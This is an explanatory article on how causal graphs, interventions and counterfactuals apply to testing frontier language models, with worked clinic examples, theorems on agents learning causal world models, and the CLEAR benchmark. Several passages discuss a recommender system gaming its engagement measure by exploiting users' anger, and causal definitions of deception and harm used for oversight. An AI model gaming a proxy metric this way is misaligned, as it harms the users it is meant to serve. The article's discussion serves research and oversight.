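# Evaluating whether frontier language models can reason about causal structure

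## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal reasoning means working out what affects what, and predicting what will happen if someone intervenes to change something. Large language models now give people advice and carry out tasks for them, so researchers have begun to test whether these models can reason causally. Most of the tests use causal graphs and a vocabulary that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop.

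A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. Following the arrows forward never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, or direct causes, and the variables that can be reached by following arrows forward from X are its descendants. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, point out that anyone who draws a graph has to declare which variables do not affect which others, and that data alone cannot prove such assumptions.

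In an imaginary study, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, although the shelves have no effect on their gums. Richer and better educated people tend to own more books and to see a dentist more often. Socioeconomic position is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects its outcome, as when social position affects gum disease by changing what people know about brushing. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it causes a less familiar problem that needs a separate example.

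A causal graph shows that X affects Y, but not how or by how much. A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, in a toy model from *Preliminaries*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), salary equals two times years of schooling plus three times years in the profession. The graph of this model has only two arrows into salary, and many other formulas would fit it.

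### Seeing and doing

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. Someone who sees that sales are low today can reasonably guess that the day is cool and that crime is low. Shutting every ice cream shop in town would also lower sales, but it would not affect crime or help anyone guess the weather. *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the same textbook, uses this case to separate conditioning from intervening, which ordinary language does not distinguish. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a certain value, which leaves the system unchanged, whereas intervening changes the system by setting the variable's value from outside.

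Pearl writes an intervention on X as do(X). On the graph, do(X) cuts every arrow into X, because the usual causes of X no longer affect its value, and leaves all other arrows in place. In a structural causal model, the same operation replaces the rule for X with a constant. So P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone fixed X at x for everybody. This is valid only if the intervention has no side effects of its own. In the textbook's counterexample, a patient forced to take a drug despite a religious objection may respond differently from one who simply received it.

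### One table, two graphs

The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the core of the subject. X is a treatment, Z is high blood pressure and Y is recovery. Half of all patients have high blood pressure, so P(Z=1) = 0.5. Of the patients with high pressure 80% receive the treatment, and of those with normal pressure 20% do. With a thousand patients, the records look like this:

| Blood pressure | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
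|---|---|---|
| High (Z=1) | 200 of 400 (0.5) | 40 of 100 (0.4) |
| Normal (Z=0) | 90 of 100 (0.9) | 320 of 400 (0.8) |
| All | 290 of 500 (0.58) | 360 of 500 (0.72) |

The treated patients do better by ten percentage points in both rows but worse by fourteen in the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites early Covid-19 figures in which the overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, even though the rate in every age group was higher in China.

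Should the clinic use the treatment? Suppose first that the nurses measured blood pressure before anyone received anything, and that doctors gave the treatment mostly to the patients with high pressure. The graph then has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y, and blood pressure is a confounder. To find out what would happen if the clinic treated everyone, cut the arrow from Z to X and see what survives the cut. The share of patients with high pressure is still one half, because the treatment does not affect it. The recovery rate in each cell of the table also stays the same, because a patient's body responds to the treatment in the same way whoever decided to give it. What does change is that treatment no longer goes mainly to one kind of patient, so each blood pressure group now counts in proportion to its size in the whole population. Written out, this is the backdoor adjustment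 formula, in which Σ stands for a sum over the possible values z of Z:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability differs from it only in the weights:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

Among the treated patients, 80% have high pressure, so the raw recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. Among the untreated it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. Half of the whole population has high pressure, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating no one gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, is +0.10. The treated patients recovered less often because they were sicker to begin with, and the clinic should use the treatment.

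Now suppose that the nurses measured blood pressure a week after treatment, and that the treatment raises it. The arrow now runs from X to Z, so Z is a mediator. Assume also that no background variable affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. No arrow enters X, so do(X) removes none, and P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X). The recovery rate is 0.58 if everyone is treated and 0.72 if no one is, an average treatment effect of −0.14.

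The ten-point advantage in each row is still real, but it is only the effect the treatment would have if blood pressure did not change. The treatment also raises the share of patients with high blood pressure from 20% to 80%, and high blood pressure lowers a patient's chance of recovery by forty points, so this route subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total effect is therefore 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. A doctor who compared only patients with equal blood pressure would miss the harm, because the treatment causes it by raising blood pressure.

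The same table therefore supports opposite decisions, and more records of the same kind would not help, because any joint distribution of X, Y and Z can come from either graph. The distribution factors as P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), which follows the order of events if blood pressure comes first, and also as P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z), which follows the order if treatment comes first. The two products are equal for every entry in the table. Choosing between the graphs requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the time on the nurse's chart.

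Pearl and colleagues make the same point with an example of 700 patients. Of those who took a drug, 78% recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not, yet the drug takers recovered more often among both men and women. Gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, so it is right to adjust for it, which gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without. They then reuse the same counts with the drug columns swapped and gender replaced by blood pressure, measured at the end of the study. In this version the drug helps by lowering blood pressure, so the combined figures give the right answer. Always splitting the data into finer groups therefore fails in this second case, as it does in the mediator case above.

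### Which variables to adjust for

With more than three variables, a general rule for choosing what to adjust for is more useful than a story. A path between X and Y is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Paths that run forward from X to Y carry the effect of X. Paths that begin with an arrow into X are backdoor paths, and they can carry correlation that is not due to X's effect on Y. According to Pearl's backdoor criterion, a set of variables is safe to adjust for if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every backdoor path. Blood pressure meets this criterion when it is a confounder but not when it is a mediator, because a mediator is a descendant of X. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so no arrow enters X from anything that affects recovery, no backdoor path exists, and the raw comparison gives the causal effect.

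Adjusting for a confounder blocks the path through it, but a path through a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants opens it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a simple example. When two fair coins are tossed, the result of one gives no information about the other. Keeping only the tosses in which at least one coin shows tails removes heads-heads and leaves three equally likely results. Among these, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails. The coins are now correlated because the cases were selected by a common effect of both.

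The same thing happens to people. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a selective school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost uncorrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the pupils. The paper's medical example comes from the first months of the pandemic in Britain, when, put simply, tests went to health workers and to members of the public who were ill enough for hospital. Among people with test results, health workers would therefore have milder disease than others, even if their work exposed them to more severe infection.

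Colliders are also why the nurse's chart is good evidence but not proof. Suppose blood pressure was measured before treatment but affects neither treatment nor recovery. Two hidden factors affect it, one that also influences who gets treated and another that also influences who recovers. Blood pressure is then a collider on the only backdoor path, so the path is already blocked, and adjusting for blood pressure would open it. Pearl uses a graph of this shape to argue that an analyst cannot tell from timing alone which figures to trust, so the analyst also needs to know which variables affect which.

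### The three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sum them up as seeing, doing and imagining.

The rung of association covers what one observation implies about another, such as how likely a treated patient is to recover. The table gives this probability directly, and it is 0.58 whichever graph is true. The rung of intervention covers what an action would bring about, such as what fraction of patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone. That fraction is 0.70 or 0.58, depending on the graph.

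Counterfactuals are the top rung. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. For example, if a woman with high blood pressure took the treatment and recovered, would she have recovered without it? Courts ask this kind of question when they decide whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act, an example from Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. The note also explains that experiments do not answer such questions because nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it.

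The numbers above show how large the gap is. In the graph where blood pressure is a confounder, suppose each patient with high pressure has a noise value U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a patient recovers with treatment if U is below 0.5, and without treatment if U is below 0.4. The woman recovered with treatment, so her U is below 0.5, and there is a four in five chance that it is also below 0.4 and she would have recovered anyway. Suppose instead that an untreated patient recovers if U is above 0.6. The recovery rates are still 0.5 and 0.4, so no trial of any size could distinguish the two models. But under the second model, the woman would certainly not have recovered without treatment, because her U is below 0.5. The graph and the experimental results therefore allow any probability from 0 to 0.8 that she would have recovered anyway. Narrowing that range requires the rules of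 a structural causal model, or some further assumption about them.

Information from a higher rung is enough to answer questions on the rungs below it, but not the other way round. A quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the available kind of data and the causal graph, without further assumptions. The average treatment effect is identifiable from the clinic's records under either graph, as long as we know which one is correct. The woman's counterfactual is not identifiable, even from a perfect trial. The average effect would not be identifiable either if blood pressure were a confounder that the nurses had never recorded. Adding patients makes estimates of identifiable quantities more precise, but it doesn't change which quantities are identifiable.

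### Five abilities that tests can measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can compare models. Reasoning effort is a setting offered by OpenAI and Anthropic that guides how much text a model generates while working through a problem.

"Causal reasoning" covers several abilities, and benchmarks differ in which they test. Shalizi (2015), in *Identifying Causal Effects from Observations*, notes that statisticians use "causal inference" for both estimating effects when the structure is known and finding the structure from data. He considers estimation easier. For language models, it helps to separate five abilities.

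1. Reading a given graph. Someone supplies the arrows, and the model has to say that blood pressure is a confounder, list the backdoor paths, or work out which variables block them.
2. Inferring a graph. The model has to supply the arrows itself, from a description of the clinic, from data, or from causal knowledge, meaning remembered facts about what causes what.
3. Answering queries from a graph. This is the step from the arrows and the table to 0.60 and 0.70, and it includes counterfactual questions.
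4. Recognising that a query has no answer. If the clinic never recorded the confounder, the right response is abstention: to decline to give a number because the evidence does not settle the question. Bareinboim (2025) builds this into the definition of the task, describing an inference engine that takes in a query, a model and data and returns whether the query is computable at all.
5. Acting on the graph. The model has to treat or withhold treatment, or choose what to find out next. If it does not know which way the arrow between treatment and blood pressure points, it could propose a trial that assigns the treatment at random and measures blood pressure at the end. High pressure in half of each group would fit the confounder graph, and 80% against 20% would fit the mediator graph.

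Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A model that splits every table by every available variable will get the confounder version of the clinic example right and the mediator version wrong, and a test that contained only confounders would not reveal the error. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that gives models a written scenario and a data file. Models have to reason about the causal structure, run the analysis in code, and abstain where the graph does not identify the answer. The results showed that a model could do well on one of these parts and poorly on another.

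## Why causal reasoning matters for safe decisions

A decision is an intervention. When a clinic decides to treat its patients, it sets the treatment from outside, so it needs P(Y | do(X)). An adviser that supplies P(Y | X) instead may recommend the wrong action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) therefore defines the outcome of an action through do(A = a), and warns that a model that predicts outcomes from observed actions does not automatically model interventions.

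### What the wrong probability costs

In the version of the clinic example where blood pressure is a confounder, an adviser that ranks the options by raw recovery rates recommends treating no one. Ten fewer patients in every hundred then recover than under the best available choice, a shortfall that decision theorists call regret. The adviser has read the records correctly, and its predictions would hold for new patients as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat as before.

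If blood pressure is a mediator, the opposite habit of always adjusting for it costs fourteen recoveries per hundred.

Confusing the two probabilities doesn't always change the decision. In the confounder version, the raw difference of −0.14 is the true effect of +0.10 plus a distortion of −0.24 from the way doctors chose whom to treat. If the distortion had been only −0.05, the raw difference would have been +0.05, and the adviser would have been right to recommend treatment, but only by luck. A history of good recommendations is therefore weak evidence that an adviser distinguishes the two probabilities.

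An adviser may also not know which graph is true. Let p be the probability that blood pressure is a confounder. Treating everyone changes the recovery rate by 0.10p − 0.14(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above about 58%. At even odds the clinic should hold off, but finding out which graph is true before deciding would add five recoveries per hundred patients on average. The clinic loses that gain if its adviser confidently assumes either graph.

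### Side effects, proxies and changed conditions

Confounding can also hide harm to something the decision-maker wants to protect. Suppose doctors know that a drug damages kidneys, so they never give it to the 20% of patients whose kidneys are already weak. They give it to half of the other patients. Kidneys fail in 3% of healthy patients with the drug and 1% without it, and in 10% of weak patients without it. In a thousand records, 12 of the 400 treated patients have kidney failure (3%), compared with 24 of the 600 untreated patients (4%), so the drug looks mildly protective. But if 30% of weak patients would have kidney failure on the drug, giving it to everyone would produce 84 failures per thousand patients, compared with 28 if nobody took it. The drug looked safe because doctors kept it from weak patients, and a policy of treating everyone would remove that protection. No record contains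 a weak patient who took the drug, so the 30% has to come from knowledge of how the drug works.

A second kind of failure comes from pursuing a measure in place of the goal. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a recommender system that is meant to benefit its users but is judged by how much time they spend on the platform. Time spent and benefit may well be correlated in past data, because useful material holds attention, but so does material that makes people angry or anxious. In a causal graph, the choice of content therefore affects time spent along two paths, one that passes through benefit and one that bypasses it. A system that tries to increase time spent can use the second path, which doesn't require benefiting users.

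Conditions may also change after deployment. In Levine's example, someone has wired a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. The rule "if cold, switch on" worked only because the switch was connected to a heater.

Causal models can help here because many changes alter only one part of the system. Suppose the clinic opens a ward where 90% of patients have high blood pressure, and blood pressure is a confounder. Someone with the causal model replaces one number, the share with high blood pressure, and keeps the four recovery rates. The forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54 with treatment and 0.44 without. Someone with only the raw rates of 58% and 72% would have to collect new data. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares models of a cause and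 its effect that learn in the causal direction with those that learn in the reverse direction. When the intervention is on the cause, the causal model adapts faster by a large factor.

### Agents that cope with new conditions

These cases show that a causal model is useful. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that for a large class of decisions, an agent cannot cope with change without one.

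Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node: a decision that the agent makes and a utility that scores the result. The remaining variables are the environment, and the agent may observe only some of them. A distributional shift is an intervention on the environment. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it from yes to no. These can be specified without knowing the graph beforehand. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability, and masking, which hides some observations from the agent. The agent is told which shift applies and responds with a policy, which is a rule for choosing a decision based on what it observes.

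The proof assumes that the environment variables include all their common causes, and that whoever analyses the agent knows the utility function. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, as when a program labels a photograph without changing what is in it. Finally, the best policy must depend on the state of the environment. In the clinic example, this condition fails if the score is a patient's chance of recovery at a given blood pressure, because treating is then better by ten points at either level. "Always treat" is the best policy however common high blood pressure becomes, so an agent can follow it without knowing anything about blood pressure.

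Under these assumptions, if an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then its policy and the utility function together determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect the utility. Each conditional probability in that model is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has zero regret, the model's graph and probabilities are exact.

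The proof recovers the causal model from the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor has to choose between an antibiotic, which cures only bacterial infections, and an antiviral, which cures only viral ones. A cure scores 1 and a failure scores 0. An observer who wants to know whether contaminated water affects which infection people have tells the doctor that with probability q someone contaminated the water supply, and with probability 1 − q someone gave every patient the virus and nothing else. If contamination makes 80% of infections bacterial, the overall chance of a bacterial infection is 0.8q. The antibiotic is the better choice when this exceeds one half, so a doctor who always chooses the better drug switches to it at q = 0.625. The observer can calculate the 80% from that switching point without examining any patients.

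The same exercise can be repeated with water that someone has made clean. If the doctor switches at q = 0.833, the chance of a bacterial infection with clean water is 0.5 / 0.833, or 60%. Making the water clean changed the chance of infection, so the graph has a directed path from water to infection. If the two had only shared a common cause, the switch points would have been the same. Richens and Everitt repeat this for each variable, holding all the others fixed, until they have every arrow and every probability.

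An imperfect doctor may switch slightly early or late. With regret of up to 0.05, the observer's estimate of the 80% could be anywhere from about 76% to 84%, and the estimate of the 60% from about 57% to 63%. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still detect the arrow. With the same error, the observer couldn't detect an arrow that raised the probability only from 60% to 62%. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, to measure how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depend on the regret bound.

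The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, with finely tuned exceptions. For instance, a variable might change the spread of an outcome but not its average. If the score depends only on the average, the agent never needs to respond to that variable, so its behaviour provides no information about the variable.

Some of the conclusion is built into the premise, because an agent that makes the best choice after every announced intervention is already answering many questions about interventions. But the premise does not obviously imply that an observer who sees one decision, scored by one utility, can recover the relations among variables that neither the observer nor the agent ever sees. The premise is also very demanding, since it covers interventions on every environment variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal graph.

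Their restriction excludes decisions that affect the environment, and therefore most of what people want AI agents to do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and proves a corresponding result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products.

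### Agents that cope with new goals

A year later, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent fully observes the current state, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

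For any agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, and the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time, an agent with no failures at depth 11 must know the transition's probability, P, to within about 0.22, and at depth 101 to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate at depth 101 must still know P to within 0.10. Even agents that often fail at long plans therefore need accurate knowledge of such transitions. This doesn't hold for rare transitions, where the error can be large relative to P.

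The proof again relies on finding the point at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. The robot can meet its goal in either of two ways, by making 100 attempts of which at most r succeed or by making 100 attempts of which more than r succeed, and its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the median number of successes, so an observer can infer the 30% from where it switches.

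Goal depth matters because the theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal about the very next state but whose policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem did not cover them, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

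Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new tasks. Suppose the state of a room consists of its temperature and the reading on a thermometer. To plan in that room, an agent has to know how each action changes the two values from one moment to the next. It doesn't have to know whether the temperature causes the reading or the reverse, and almost any table of transition probabilities is compatible with both. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know the causal direction to decide whether to open a window.

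Later work relaxes the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent cannot avoid learning its environment by acting at random some of the time, although the model recovered from such an agent is less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case requirement with a bound on average regret, which is much closer to what a benchmark measures. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, bring the argument closer to language models by proving that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have predictive models of part of their world. The breadth of the task still matters, because a policy that is optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about its environment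 (*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, 2026).

### Acting on a model and answering questions about it

These theorems establish that an observer could reconstruct a model from what an agent does, but they do not predict exam results. Levine stresses that the 2024 theorem does not establish how the agent represents that model internally, or whether it does so at all. Richens and colleagues say their own theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning.

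A language model could therefore fail a written test and still act on a causal model. It might adjust a factory's pumps correctly each time someone reroutes the pipes, but give the wrong answer when asked which variable is the confounder. It is at least as easy to imagine a model that explains Simpson's paradox perfectly but relies on the totals when asked for a recommendation from a spreadsheet. Neither theorem rules out such a model, because neither concerns explanations.

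Poor decisions also do not prove that an agent lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned one and still exceed the regret bound because it plans badly. In that case, examining the network's internal activations might reveal knowledge that its behaviour does not show.

The contrapositive of the 2024 theorem may be its most useful form for safety. If an agent's policy does not encode a good causal model, its regret exceeds the bound under at least one of the shifts, so there is some change of conditions that the agent will handle badly. The theorem does not identify that change or give any reason to expect it in practice, so it is a reason to test widely but cannot replace the tests.

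It does suggest how to build them. An evaluator can keep the goal fixed, announce a change to one mechanism, and check whether the decision changes when it should. In the infection example, a test at q = 0.7 alone is nearly worthless, because a model that prescribes antibiotics to everyone passes it. That model fails a test at q = 0.55, where the antiviral is better. An evaluation therefore needs tests on both sides of the point where the best decision changes, because adding more on one side would not expose such a model. Nayebi notes a corresponding limit, which is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

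### Harm, intention, deception and incentives

Overseers also have reason to want causal answers because several of the things they worry about have causal definitions. Richens and Everitt cite definitions of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson, of intention and deception by Ward and colleagues, and of incentives by Everitt and colleagues.

The counterfactual account defines harm by comparing how a person fared with how the same person would have fared under some default action, such as no treatment. The two models of patients with high blood pressure described earlier, which no trial can tell apart, show why average effects are not enough to assess harm. In the first model, the treatment saves 10% of these patients and harms none. In the second, it saves 50% but prevents another 40% from recovering, a difference that would presumably matter to a regulator.

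An account of intention has to separate what an agent aims at from what it only foresees. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that cures an infection but causes nausea. The doctor would have no reason to prescribe it if the patient were certain to be cured anyway, but would still prescribe it if the patient were certain to feel sick anyway, so the doctor intends the cure and not the nausea. Deception builds on intention, since to deceive someone is, roughly, to intentionally cause them to believe something false that one does not believe oneself. By this standard, a model that passes on an honest error is not deceiving anyone, even though the listener still ends up with a false belief.

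A designer can often identify an agent's incentives from the graph alone. If a directed path runs from the agent's decision through some variable to the agent's utility, the agent may be able to score better by controlling that variable. In the recommender's graph, such a path runs from content through the user's anger to time spent. A designer who draws the graph can notice this before training and might then choose a measure of success that anger does not affect.

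An overseer could apply these definitions by asking a model what would have happened without its action, or which outcomes its plan depends on. Richens and colleagues list AI safety proposals that need a predictive model of the agent and its surroundings, for instance to check that a plan is safe before anyone carries it out. The obstacle they see is that AI systems may become competent in domains that people cannot yet model. They offer their theorem as a partial remedy, because it guarantees that an overseer can extract a model from any sufficiently competent agent.

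The remedy is not enough to determine harm. Richens and Everitt claim that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a causal model that can support methods built on these definitions. But their proof recovers a model only at the rung of intervention, one below counterfactual harm. Nayebi proves that knowing the exact effects of every action does not, in general, determine what would have happened to the same case under a different action. Both models of the blood pressure patients produce the same best decisions, so watching a perfect doctor cannot show which model is true. An overseer who receives an answer about harm to an individual should therefore ask what further assumptions the answer depends on.

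### A measure of capability

A causal model that is useful to a careful adviser is also useful to an agent with bad aims. Richens and Everitt prove, as the converse of their main result, that anyone who has the causal model of an environment can work out the best policy for any utility function defined on its variables, with no further data. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. True beliefs matter as well, since a pizza drone whose map marks a motorway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic, but correcting the map also helps a drone deliver a bomb.

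Better causal reasoning fixes mistakes about how to reach a goal, but it does not fix a badly chosen goal. For example, a recommender built to hold people's attention can exploit their anger without any malice. It does so only by accident if it cannot tell what holds their attention, but an accurate model of what makes each user angry lets it do so reliably, and its makers will see their chosen measure improve.

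The theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and wants to learn its causal model. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't easily infer it from behaviour. Levine notes that when both the goal and the model are unknown, behaviour alone cannot in principle determine them without further assumptions, because many pairings of a goal with a model produce the same actions. An agent that lets a patient deteriorate may want the patient to recover but misunderstand the drug, or it may understand the drug and want something else. A high score on a separate test of causal reasoning would make a misunderstanding less likely. An overseer can therefore use the score as evidence about what the agent could have foreseen, but not as evidence that the agent is safe. Some proposals that Richens and colleagues mention try to keep the benefit of causal reasoning and avoid the danger by building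 systems that only answer questions and pursue no goals in the world.

Developers report capability and safety separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released with the model, describes evaluations of coding, agentic, reasoning, multimodal, computer-use and mathematical abilities, and of skills in finance, cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also assesses whether the model behaves in misaligned ways. The summary of these evaluations does not name causal reasoning, although it would fit under "reasoning" or among the "many other abilities" left unlisted. Assessed risk can rise as capabilities improve. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the series, Claude Sonnet 5, reports gains in agentic performance and rates the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported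 the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

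## Reading a causal graph that is given

In the simplest test of causal reasoning, an evaluator writes out a graph, arrow by arrow, and asks a model questions about it. The answers follow from the arrows alone, so a short program can compute them, and the model needs no data or knowledge of the subject. Many of these tests name the variables with letters or numbers so that remembered facts about medicine or insurance can't help.

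### From arrows to adjustment sets

One graph has five variables and seven arrows: A → C, A → X, B → C, B → Y, C → X, C → Y and X → Y. It could describe another version of the clinic, in which X is the treatment, Y is recovery, and C is blood pressure measured before treatment. A is income, which affects both blood pressure and who can afford treatment. B is an inherited kidney condition, unknown to the doctors, that raises blood pressure and slows recovery.

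The easiest questions need a single look-up. For example, the parents of X are A and C. Finding the ancestors of Y takes several look-ups, because an ancestor is any variable from which you can reach Y by following one or more arrows forward. In this graph, the other four variables are all ancestors of Y.

Harder questions concern three variables at a time. In a chain, such as A → C → Y, an effect passes through the middle variable. In a fork, such as X ← C → Y, the middle variable is a common cause, and in A → C ← B it is a collider. C appears in all three roles, so whether it is a collider depends on the path. C is a confounder of X and Y. A and B are too, because each affects either X or Y directly and the other through C.

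Five paths connect X and Y: the arrow from X to Y, and four backdoor paths. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either of these:

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z
- a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them (the "d" is for "directional"). The graph then implies that the two are independent among cases with the same values of Z.

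Pearl's backdoor criterion amounts to a d-separation test with some extra conditions. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, put it in a form that a program can check. Delete the arrows that leave X, test whether Z d-separates X from Y in the graph that remains, and reject any Z that contains X, Y or a descendant of X. In the example, the deletion removes only X → Y, which leaves the four backdoor paths:

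| Backdoor path | Adjust for C | Adjust for A and B | Adjust for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ← C → Y | blocked | open | blocked |
| X ← A → C → Y | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| X ← C ← B → Y | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| X ← A → C ← B → Y | open | blocked | blocked |

C is the most obvious confounder, but adjusting for C alone opens the last path, where C is a collider. Adjusting for only A and B leaves the first path open. Three of the eight possible sets block every path and are therefore valid: A and C, B and C, and all three variables. If the clinic has income and blood pressure on file, it doesn't need to test for the kidney condition.

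### CLEAR and its four criteria

*CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,808 questions like these, in 20 tasks, on random graphs with four to nine variables. The tasks range from naming a graph's variables to judging whether a causal effect is identifiable. The questions also vary in form. A model may have to list all the backdoor paths, for example, or find the shortest, count them, pick one from several options or judge whether a proposed path qualifies.

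GPT-4 answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The other five models, which included GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, scored around 40%. All six scored above 50% on the basic tasks, but most averaged below 40% on the harder ones.

Chen and colleagues proposed four criteria for understanding causal graphs, based on how a model that understood them would behave. They doubted that any single passing score could define understanding.

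The model should do better than random guessing, and all six did on average. This rules out little beyond the possibility that they learned nothing relevant, because a model can also beat chance by exploiting some quirk of the questions.

A model's performance should not depend on the type of question. Someone who knows what a backdoor path is can list the paths as well as recognise one. This criterion is meant to identify models that can only recognise a correct answer when someone else proposes it. The models were much better at yes-or-no questions than at finding or counting things, and for three of them the gap between the best and worst question type exceeded 35 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap is due to chance. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a complete list of paths.

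A model should also be able to apply a definition it is given. When the prompt included the definition of a backdoor path, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about such paths rose from 44.4% to 62.5%, while that of InternLM2-Math-20B, a smaller open model, fell from 29.2% to 18.1%. The smaller model could not apply the definition. This criterion therefore separates knowing a term from being able to use it, at least for models that don't already know the definition and so can gain from seeing it.

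The last criterion is that a model should do no better on a task than on the tasks it depends on. A model must recognise chains, forks and colliders to find backdoor paths, and must find backdoor paths to judge an adjustment set, so its accuracy should not rise from one step to the next. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed this order. The other models did better on some later step than on one it depends on, which suggests that they did not reach those answers by reasoning from the graph. This is the most interesting of the four criteria, but the evidence is weak. The comparison used only yes-or-no questions, with 24 for each of these three tasks, so a single answer changes a score by about four percentage points. A model can also overlook one of the four backdoor paths in the example above and still judge correctly that A and C are enough.

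Open questions are also harder to grade because they can have more than one correct answer. If the answer key lists A and C as the adjustment set, a program that compares strings will mark B and C wrong, even if that set is also valid. Chen and colleagues graded such answers by hand. Vaidya and colleagues instead wrote a checker that accepts any valid set, and reran 126 of CLEAR's "find one" problems on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one audited group of 21 valid answers that the checker had selected, 11 differed from the key.

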